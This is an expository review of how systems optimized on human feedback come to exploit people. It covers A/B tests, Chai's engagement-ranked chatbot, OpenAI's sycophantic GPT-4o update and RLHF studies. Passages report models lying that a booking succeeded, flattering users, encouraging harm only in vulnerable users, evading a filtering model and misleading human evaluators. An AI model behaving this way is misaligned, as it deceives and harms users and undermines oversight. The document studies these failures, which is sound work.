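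The researchers then tested the pictures on 154 people in online experiments. When people chose between two versions of a picture, they picked the original about 30% of the time and the optimized one 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the method. But a single edit made before any optimization, with an instruction such as making the product more appealing, won 56% to 62% of its comparisons. Only one of the three optimization methods did significantly better than this single edit. Most of the effect therefore came from what the image editor had already learned about attractive pictures, and optimization added little to people's preference.

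Whether a winning picture was an exploit depends on the edit. Evening light makes a house look attractive without changing its rooms. Better furniture is a good reason to book a hotel, unless the image editor added furniture the hotel doesn't have. Cherep and colleagues also had an AI model even out incidental differences between the two pictures, such as background and lighting, before people chose. After three passes, people picked the optimized version less often, so part of their preference had apparently depended on the presentation. However, this process can also remove differences that a buyer would reasonably care about.

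## Chatbots trained on users' approval and attention

Chatbots start with an even bigger advantage than the image editor that produced the optimized photographs. A language model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing, including flattery, sales talk and excuses. If a company then trains it on users' reactions, the model can already produce these tactics, so the search doesn't have to invent them. Chatbots are therefore a good test of what blind search adds to a system that has already learned a lot about people, though not of what the search can find unaided.

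### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected replies to hold its users' attention. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model that Chai had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. A second, smaller language model was trained on records of what users did after earlier replies. It estimated from the recent conversation and a possible reply whether the user would keep talking. For each message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score.

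Suppose a user says she is going to bed. Most of the chatbot's drafts wish her good night, but 5% hint at a secret that she will only hear if she stays. If the predictor always ranks these hints highest, she sees one whenever any of the four drafts contains it, which happens about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). With sixteen drafts, this rises to 56%. But the method only chooses among drafts and leaves the chatbot unchanged, so it can't produce such a reply if the chatbot never writes one.

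In one A/B test, Chai gave new users one of three predictors or none, and followed them for thirty days:

| What the predictor estimated | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer when they find the replies captivating, but a chatbot that makes it awkward to leave would also score well. The first predictor was trained only to prolong conversations, yet its users also asked for a different reply 8.7% less often, which is some evidence that they liked the selected replies. But this predictor brought back fewer people than the second one, so the replies that prolong a conversation aren't always the ones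 that make people return. None of these measures shows how many of the selected replies were exploits.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

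OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no comparison of the update with and without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

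Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. Someone who enjoys flattery will reward it in both training and the test. Similarly, in the robot hand example, more judgements from the same camera would have confirmed the mistake. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

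A different approval signal can produce a different fault. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions and tested it on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Giving more weight to predicted reactions in training earned the chatbot more real ones. But the version that gave them the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, a habit Chai's signal would have discouraged. It may have done this because people like to react with "Love" to a friendly goodbye.

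### Simulated users and a vulnerable minority

Companies rarely publish enough to show what such training does to individual users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its maker had trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, and training then made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely.

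The original model almost always behaved acceptably, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful behavior that earned better ratings. For example, when a booking tool failed, it told users, who couldn't see the error, that it had booked their ticket. In another setting, it encouraged simulated users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because the researchers had instructed those users to reward support for such plans.

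In the most important experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. A hypothetical example shows why training favors this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable. A responsible reply gets a thumbs-up from 20% of the vulnerable users and 80% of the others, while a harmful reply gets one from 90% of the vulnerable users and 10% of the others. If each user gets one reply, a model that always replies responsibly gets 788 thumbs-ups, while one that gives harmful replies only to the vulnerable users gets 802.

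| Strategy | Thumbs-up from the other 980 | Thumbs-up from the vulnerable 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible with everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Harmful with everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Targeting the vulnerable users raises the total by less than 2%, so it would hardly show in the company's average figures. In the study, the models trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

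To target vulnerable users, the model needed some sign of who they were. Each simulated user came with a short description, which for the vulnerable ones often implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that the targeting also worked without these hints, so the model could use other differences between the two groups. A program that only counted ratings for each reply would have been much worse at connecting differently worded descriptions of the same kind of person.

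The researchers tried to prevent the harm by using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it led training to favour harmful behaviour that the other model was less likely to detect. The chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

These experiments show that the training method can find and target a vulnerable minority, but not how many real users would reward such behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users tended to give favourable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The study didn't train a model on these ratings, but it suggests that doing so could reward some harmful behaviour.

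### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to measure the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach that also trained the robot hand. In one task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked.

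For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to people's general preferences between chatbots and one fitted to their judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they used a surrogate for human evaluators, which approved any program that passed two very easy tests. The models' answers became barely more accurate after training, but people approved them more often:

| Training | Rise in approval, in points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
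|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, people did worse than chance once the model had been trained. Before training, the story model already invented evidence, but much of it was irrelevant or absurd. After training, its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

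Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna later reported serious problems with this experiment in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. Under these conditions, training did little to reward accuracy.

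Fluri and Chandna reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model that could read the whole story. They also gave the story to the reward model. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen defends the original setup as realistic.

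The finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still holds despite the critique, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Selecting for approval can teach a model to mislead people when the model has little chance of finding the truth and its judge can't check the answer. When a correct answer was available and easier to recognize, the same kind of training seems to have made the model more accurate.

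### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two texts and explained their choice. One method trained the models to imitate the winning texts, and a second also trained them to predict the audience's explanations.

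A larger model then checked the texts for harmful content. With the second method, the share it flagged changed as follows:

| Type of content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
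| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6% for disinformation in Qwen's posts. But the 14% increase in misrepresentation in Llama's pitches amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Llama's posts also became more accurate as they grew more popular. When El and Zou described the simulated people with age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average.

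They also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. So the surrogate audience helped the model learn something that works on people, but deception probably explains little of the preference. If the checker flags 2.6% of pitches and all of those win instead of half, the win rate rises by only 1.3 percentage points. The other five points or so above 50% must come from pitches the checker considered honest.

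The two training methods are also a small test of how much it helps to model an audience's thoughts. Most of the improvement from training came from imitating the winners. In direct contests, the method that predicted the explanations beat the simpler one by an average of only 0.2 percentage points for sales, 1.2 for elections and 1.6 for social media.

### How much flattery precedes the feedback

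Models can acquire sycophancy before anyone trains them on approval. Developers usually build a chatbot in three stages. It first learns to predict text (pre-training), then imitates examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models after each stage. Much of their sycophancy was present before the last stage, which often added little or nothing. The second stage's training examples seemed to expose the models to the most sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows models through 741 saved versions, cites earlier work in which a model began very early in pre-training to favour answers that a user had suggested.

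Other research finds that human preferences play a larger role in sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains theoretically how preference training can increase agreement with users and proposes a correction to prevent this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference training and similar methods increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it.

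These findings can all be true. If a model is already sycophantic, preferences that mildly favour agreement may not change it much, but a strong new signal still could. The GPT-4o update may be an example, since it changed the later stages of training and the result was noticeable within days. The stages of training also overlap, because OpenAI takes some of its examples of good answers from existing models, which may already have learned to please people. The controlled studies used models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they don't show how often larger and more recent chatbots would learn the same behaviour.

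### Separating prior knowledge from feedback

Several of these experiments keep the model's prior knowledge fixed and change the feedback. In the clearest comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct instead of for appearing correct. The resulting models were more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. In both cases, the models could argue convincingly because of their knowledge of human writing, but the feedback determined whether training favoured convincing errors.

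Irvine and colleagues compared Chai's usual chatbot with one that other developers had trained on different text, each with and without the response predictor. Switching to the other chatbot alone made conversations 16.4% longer, and adding the predictor alone made them 36.9% longer. Making both changes lengthened them by 54.3%, close to the sum of the two effects. The chatbot's training text and the predictor's training on users therefore contributed separately to conversation length.

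This test still doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of prior knowledge. Both chatbots had learned from human writing, as had the language model Chai used to build its predictor. The test also measured how long people talked, not whether anything misled them.

No experiment described here uses approval feedback to train a model that has learned nothing from human writing. This would be hard to do, because such a model could hardly produce a sentence for people to rate. A more practical test would train two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with as much flattery removed as possible, and then give both the same approval signal. If the second model also learned to flatter people, feedback could teach a model to flatter as well as reinforce flattery it had learned from text.

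## How many human responses blind search needs

A chatbot that has already learned from human writing how to flatter needs little feedback to start flattering its users, but a search that begins with random variants has to discover everything from people's responses. The number of responses it needs depends on how much chance affects each one and how many variants are possible.

### Telling a better variant from a lucky one

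If 1.5% of people click on a headline, 1,000 showings bring 15 clicks on average, but 11 or 19 would be no surprise. A common rule, which Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power Analysis is Essential*, gives the number of people an A/B test needs for each version:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the current click rate and δ is the smallest improvement the test should detect. By convention, the test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, and detect an improvement of size δ 80% of the time. This requires n to be large enough that δ is about 2.8 times the typical random error in the difference between the two click rates. The square of that error is 2p(1 − p)/n, so n has to be about 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ², or roughly 16p(1 − p)/δ².

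With a click rate of 1.5%, p(1 − p) is 0.0148. A test needs about 105,000 people per version to detect a relative gain of 10%, from 1.5% to 1.65%, and about 4,200 per version to detect a gain of 50%.

Most changes to a website have much smaller effects. Kohavi and colleagues put the typical gain below 1%. They cite Airbnb, where 250 experiments on search results raised the share of visitors who booked by 6% in total. The successful experiments added 0.3% each on average, which implies that about 20 of the 250 succeeded.

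Small tests also produce false winners. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of web elements raised the click rate by 55% in a test of 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about two to three million users each. They estimated gains of 0.16% to 0.73%, and chance could explain all three.

Upworthy's tests were small by this standard. Based on the totals that Matias and colleagues give for the archive, each package was shown about 3,570 times on average, enough to detect a gain of a little over 50%. A test would need about 2 million readers per version to detect the 2.3% gain that Robertson and colleagues found for one extra negative word.

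A search can make progress even when individual tests are unreliable, because it only has to keep the better version more often than the worse one. If two headlines are each shown to 3,570 readers, one that is truly 10% better gets more clicks about 70% of the time, and one that is 2.3% better does so about 55% of the time. An operator who runs thousands of tests and always keeps the headline with more clicks will gradually pick up improvements of both sizes, but will also keep many headlines that won by luck.

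Detecting a strong exploit takes far fewer responses. In the invented shop, 11% of visitors clicked on "Continue" and 4.5% on "Try membership". Fewer than 300 visitors per text would have been enough to detect that difference. A search with little traffic detects only large effects, so it will favour exploits wherever they raise the response signal much more than honest improvements do.

### Many variants and many dimensions

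Each additional variant adds to the number of showings needed. A standard result on multi-armed bandits is that finding the best variant requires showing each inferior one a number of times roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between its click rate and the best one. Close rivals therefore need far more showings than clearly worse variants. The total also includes a factor that grows slowly with the number of variants, because having more of them makes it more likely that a poor one gets lucky. Ignoring that factor and using the earlier figures as rough estimates of the showings per headline, a test with 90 clearly worse headlines and 10 close rivals needs about 90 × 4,200 + 10 × 105,000, or 1.4 million showings.

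The bigger problem is that most things a program could vary have far more than a hundred versions. A sign-up page with ten elements and two options for each has 1,024 versions, though a program can improve it with ten comparisons if the elements don't affect one another. The photographs that Gaziv and colleagues altered have 150,528 values each. A program that tries one value at a time needs at least one judgement per value to find the best direction for a small change. At one perfectly reliable judgement a second, a single step takes about 42 hours. Gaziv and colleagues used 200 to 2,000 steps, depending on the size limit, so one picture would take from almost a year to nine and a half years of continuous judging.

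Real judgements are also noisy. To save time, a program could change all the values at once in a random pattern and ask people whether the picture looked more like a cat. A random pattern typically has only about 1/388 of the effect of the best pattern of the same size (388 is the square root of 150,528). The smallest optimized patterns that Veerabadran and colleagues tested shifted people's choices by about two percentage points. If the effects of separate values simply add up, a random pattern of that size would shift them by about 0.005 points. By the sample-size rule, detecting the effect of that one pattern would take about 1.5 billion judgements per version, so blind search on live viewers could hardly have found these pictures.

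### The limits of a few judges

Researchers have long tried to run searches with a single judge. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program shows a person candidates, such as pictures, and she picks the ones she likes. The program then shows her altered copies of her choices. Most of these systems follow Richard Dawkins's Blind Watchmaker program, in which users bred drawings of imaginary creatures.

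The main difficulty is that people get tired. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) notes that this happens after relatively few generations. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), one user can't reach most significant discoveries in a single session, and her standards are likely to change along the way. If she looks at 15 pictures per generation and stops after 20 generations, the program gets 300 judgements, about 1/500 of what it would need for one step through the pixel values.

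Researchers have found several ways to make better use of a judge's time. In *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009), people choose between two candidates instead of comparing a whole panel as the robot's judges did. Other systems let users continue from promising results that others have found. *Interactive Ant Colony Optimisation (iACO) for Early Lifecycle Software Design* (2012) describes models that learn to predict a user's ratings, so the user has to give fewer. *Deep Interactive Evolution* limits the search to one kind of picture, such as faces or shoes, which leaves less to explore.

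Commercial systems largely avoid this kind of fatigue because they don't ask anyone to judge anything. Someone at a slot machine can make 1,200 bets in an hour because she wants to play, and each bet also counts as a response.

### Three ways to save responses

People who understand the audience can supply good variants. Choosing each word of a 15-word headline from a vocabulary of 10,000 gives 10⁶⁰ possible headlines, almost all of them gibberish. Upworthy's writers narrowed these to about 25 per story before any reader saw one. Language models can now do this too, as Chai's chatbot did with its drafts.

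A response predictor saves responses by generalizing from variants people have already seen. The researchers behind *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* trained several programs on Upworthy tests from before October 2014, then had them pick the winners of 2,892 pairs of later headlines. They included only pairs with a clear difference in clicks, so a typical pair would be harder to predict. The results were:

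| Method | Correct winners |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter language model, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Classifier that uses only words and word pairs, trained on past winners | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline would win | 72.1% |
| The same 8-billion-parameter model, trained on click records | 86.5% |

The simple classifier had learned nothing about readers except which words appeared in winning and losing headlines, yet it did almost as well as Opus. The tests in the training data recorded roughly 100 million showings if they were of average size, but once trained, the programs could score a new headline without more human responses. Some signals are harder to predict, and no method that used only text got far above chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

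A surrogate can replace people during the search. Gaziv and colleagues could alter 100 pictures in under five minutes on one graphics processor. They recruited 119 people only to measure the effect of the finished pictures.

### Responses used in the cases

| Case | Human responses used in the search | Source of variants | Delay before the signal | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Unknown (about 900 comparisons for the backflip) | Random movements at first, then learned ones | Unknown, probably seconds | Response predictor |
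| Upworthy's headlines | 538 million showings, 8.2 million clicks | Writers and editors | Seconds to minutes | Variants from people |
| Amazon's Prime pages | Unknown | Designers | Seconds to minutes for a sign-up | Variants from people |
| Slot machines | Unknown | Designers | Seconds for the next bet | Variants from people |
| EA's matchmaking | 36.9 million matches | All possible pairings | Eight hours in the simulation | Response predictor, simulated players |
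| Twitter's feed | Unknown | Users' posts | Seconds to minutes for a reaction | Variants from people, response predictor |
| Two-option game | Choices of 484 people | Adversary's own attempts | Seconds | Surrogate |
| Gaziv's altered photographs | None | Small steps from a photograph | No human signal | Surrogate |
| Chai's chatbot | Unknown | Language model | One message, or 30 days for retention | Variants from a model trained on human writing, response predictor |

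Every case used at least one shortcut, so none shows what a search could find using only random variants and live responses. The robot hand comes closest, but its policy was trained on a predictor's scores.

The number of responses is unknown in five of the nine cases. Companies presumably have these figures, but outsiders cannot tell whether a misleading design took a thousand responses to find or a hundred million.

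### What blind search can reach

Blind search works best when the same situation comes up often, failed attempts do little harm, the response comes quickly, and each small change brings a gain on its own. The invented example of the cancellation screens meets three of these conditions. Thousands of people tried to leave, a failed version did the company little harm, and each change improved results in its own test. But the response was slow, because the company had to wait a month to see who was still paying.

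When people's responses take a long time to measure, a search can build on its own results less often. If each round takes a month, the search gets twelve rounds a year, however many people take part. Headline tests that last an hour allow thousands of rounds a year. Running many tests at once lets a company compare more variants in each round, but it doesn't add rounds, because each round has to wait for the results of the one before.

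A plan is much harder to find if it raises the response signal only when complete. Suppose a deception has ten steps and there are ten ways to carry out each one. If each correct step raises the signal, a program can find the right steps one at a time by trying at most 100 variants. If only the complete sequence raises it, the program has to find one sequence among ten billion.

A fraudster might befriend a lonely man for six months before asking him for money. A program rewarded only for the money would get no reward during those months, so nothing would reinforce the friendship. But a program rewarded for long conversations could learn to befriend people from that reward alone. If its operator later began to reward payments, the search would only have to find the request for money. A search may therefore reach a long deception if other rewards happen to reinforce the early steps.

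One-off deceptions offer even less to learn from. If someone tries to trick a particular bank official into releasing a single payment, the first failed attempt may alert the bank. Blind search works better for ordinary phishing, because a criminal can send different messages to millions of people and keep the one that gets the most passwords.

### Large platforms

Large companies have far more responses than Upworthy did. Kohavi and colleagues report that Microsoft runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. Suppose a service has 500 million users a week and each takes part in one test. At 105,000 people per version, it could run about 2,400 two-version tests a week, or more if each user took part in several.

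This greatly reduces the problem of noise, since a company with 100 times as many users can detect effects a tenth of the size. But it doesn't make a slow signal arrive sooner, turn a one-off deception into a repeated one, or make pixel-by-pixel search practical. Measuring the effect of a single random pattern by comparing two versions of a picture, at 1.5 billion judgements each, would use up six weeks of responses from that service.

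### Simulated people as a source of responses

Language models that simulate users could supply almost unlimited responses without delay. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how well their responses predict those of real people.

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most favourable results. The Amazon team based its simulated customers on records of real shoppers' behaviour. When the simulated customers saw both versions together, they predicted the better one in 75% of tests that measured clicks and 80% of tests that measured subscriptions. When they rated each version separately, they were right only 40% to 45% of the time. There were only 20 tests of each kind, and the researchers had excluded more than half of the original candidates because the real result was unclear.

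Another Amazon team was more cautious about similar figures. For *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), Hut and Masoero simulated 67 marketing tests, each with 1,000 simulated customers matched to real ones. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. However, predicting an improvement every time would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the real experiment would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulation also leaned towards predicting improvements, which helped its score because most real effects were positive. Hut and Masoero therefore found no clear evidence that it could tell good changes from bad ones.

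It also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. Correcting the predictions with real customers' earlier behaviour reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the tests. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) likewise cites earlier work suggesting that simulations may get the direction of an effect right but not its strength.

Adding personal details to simulated readers doesn't necessarily help them predict what real readers will choose. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) gave two language models the same Upworthy headlines. A panel of ten invented people picked the winning headline 39% of the time with one model and 42% with the other. When the models answered as a generic reader, they were right 55% and 62% of the time. A less controlled comparison on Reddit posts favoured the panel, so the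 result may not hold everywhere.

Simulated people may be least reliable when a search tries something new. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines 417 Upworthy tests in which only one of two headlines was a question. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini also predicted a drop, but only 39% as large. After the researchers adjusted its answers using real clicks, the remaining error in the best methods' estimates could be due to chance. But they warn that an adjustment that worked on earlier changes can fail on a new kind of change, and that only human data can reveal the failure, a problem that a program looking for an untried exploit would also face.

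Targeting individuals is also difficult. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulations of particular people based on detailed information about them scored 74.8% for accuracy, compared with 74.6% for simulations that used only demographic facts and 62.9% for random answers. An exploit that works only on a certain kind of person depends on an interaction, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects in psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of interactions.

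Simulations can still reduce the number of real responses needed by screening variants. If a company tried 1,000 texts on simulated people and tested the best ten on real people, it would need about 1 million real people instead of 105 million, at 105,000 per text. This only helps if the texts that work on real people pass the screening, and a search against simulated people will also select texts that exploit errors in the simulation. Some texts found this way do also work on real people, as El and Zou's sales pitches did.

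## Whether optimizing against human responses amounts to modelling humans

A company that tests its texts on simulated people is clearly using a model of people, but it is less clear whether a program that only counts clicks has one. The broad definition in *Thoughts on Human Models* covers response predictors, and a tally of clicks also records how people respond. Yet nothing in the invented shop's program represents a visitor or her mistake. Systems differ greatly in how much they model people, so it is more useful to ask how much modelling each one does than whether it does any.

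### Five levels of modelling

| Level | What the system holds | Example from the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stored winner | The best variant so far and its score | "Continue" got 110 clicks from 1,000 visitors |
| Response predictor | A function from variants to expected responses | Short, vague texts get more clicks |
| Representation of individual users | Something that stands for each user and changes with her behaviour | This visitor clicks quickly, so vague texts work on her |
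| Model of untried actions | Predictions of how people would react to something new, including a series of actions | A price beside "Continue" would cut its clicks to about 25 |
| Model of beliefs and desires | Variables for what people think and want | She thinks the button leads to the delivery page, and she wants her order |

A response predictor also scores untested texts, such as "Next", because they resemble texts it has data on. But a price beside the button resembles nothing in the shop's records, so a system needs some information about what causes people to click to predict the effect of adding one.

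The cases fall roughly as follows:

| Case | What the system held | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Upworthy's headlines, Amazon's Prime pages | Counts of clicks or sign-ups | Stored winner |
| Robot hand | Predictor fitted to the judges' choices | Response predictor |
| EA's matchmaking | Predictor that uses each player's last ten matches | Representation of individual users |
| YouTube's recommender | A vector for each user | Representation of individual users |
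| Two-option game | Network that imitates a player's choices | Model of untried actions |
| Lang and Forré's proposal for training robots | Variables for the judge's beliefs | Model of beliefs and desires |

The table covers only the software. Upworthy's writers and Amazon's designers had detailed ideas about their audiences, so each organization as a whole did far more modelling than its testing program. The altered photographs are hard to categorize because the image classifiers imitated part of human vision but had no data on the people who later saw the pictures. Chatbots are even harder to categorize, because they have learned from text full of descriptions of what people believe and want, and users' ratings alone can't show how much of that learning a chatbot uses when it flatters someone.

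### Three tests that separate the levels

The levels lead to different predictions about what happens when something changes. Each of the following tests allows the system only a few new responses after the change, because a search with enough fresh data can relearn almost anything.

One test is to try the system on new people. Suppose the shop attracts visitors who were tricked by a "Continue" button elsewhere and now read every label. A program that stored the winning text keeps showing "Continue", and so does a response predictor that takes only the text as input. A system that represents individuals could detect that a visitor reads slowly and show her a different text. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender passed a version of this test when it polarized users whose starting preferences had not appeared in its training.

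Another test is to introduce a new kind of variant or change what people can see. The robot hand's reward predictor would probably have failed this test, since it could not predict how OpenAI's white lines would affect the judges.

Researchers can also give the system a new goal. If the shop's owner now wants as few mistaken sign-ups as possible, his click counts won't help, because they don't distinguish willing members from confused ones. A system using a model with a variable for the visitor's belief could search for text that makes this belief accurate. One part of a system may be reusable for a new goal while another is not. In the investment game, Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries with two different goals against the same network, so the network contained a reusable model of investors, but each adversary had learned tactics only for its own goal.

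None of these tests proves that a system represents beliefs, because a program with records from thousands of other shops might correctly predict the effect of a printed price without any variable for what visitors think.

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known argument holds that anything that successfully controls a system must contain a model of it. Conant and Ashby claimed to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They infer in the abstract that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by modelling its environment. If they were right, a program that reliably gets people to click would have to model people.

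Their theorem is about three quantities: the state of a system S, the action of a regulator R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

This is zero when the outcome never varies.

Suppose a regulator keeps a greenhouse at 20°C by setting the heater to high on cold days, low on mild days and off on hot days. On mild days, setting the heater to high and opening a vent also gives 20°C. A regulator that tosses a coin on mild days to choose between low heat and high heat with the vent open does just as well, but it is needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Its actions then match the states, and Conant and Ashby call this match a model.

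This is much weaker than the title suggests, because it covers only the simplest of the best regulators rather than every good one. The match can also be trivial. If the greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather, the simplest regulator leaves the heater off every day, and its actions contain no information about the weather. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either, since a greenhouse that is always at 45°C also has an entropy of zero. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the paper's opening perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

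A program that shows "Continue" to every visitor is like the heater that is always off, because its action doesn't depend on who arrives. Even if the theorem applied to this program, it would guarantee only an empty model of the visitors.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every successful regulator by changing what it means to have a model. They start with a set of pairs, each made up of a regulator state and an environment state. Every pair counts as success and leads only to pairs in the set. In each regulator state, an observer can interpret the regulator as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that regulator state. They prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently as the regulator acts and senses the results.

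On this account, the attributed beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, but it has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The finished shop program is close to the doorstop. Whether something has a model also depends partly on how an observer chooses to interpret it, although the patterns that make the interpretation work are real. The theorem is therefore very general, but because it applies even to a doorstop, it can't settle whether a click counter has an interesting model.

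### Agents that cope with many environments or goals

Two more recent theorems support the argument better, because they show that an outsider could recover a detailed model from the agent's choices.

A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and how strongly, so it predicts what happens if someone changes one of them. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent's choices are close to the best possible after every local change to its environment, and after random mixtures of such changes, then its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score.

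Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It loses 10 points if it gets wet and 2 if it carries the umbrella. It rains only on cloudy days, with an unknown probability r. Experimenters who can control the clouds tell the agent what share m of mornings will be cloudy, but the agent can't see the sky. It should carry the umbrella whenever 10 × m × r is more than 2. If it starts to do so when m passes 40%, the experimenters can infer from its choices alone that r is 50%.

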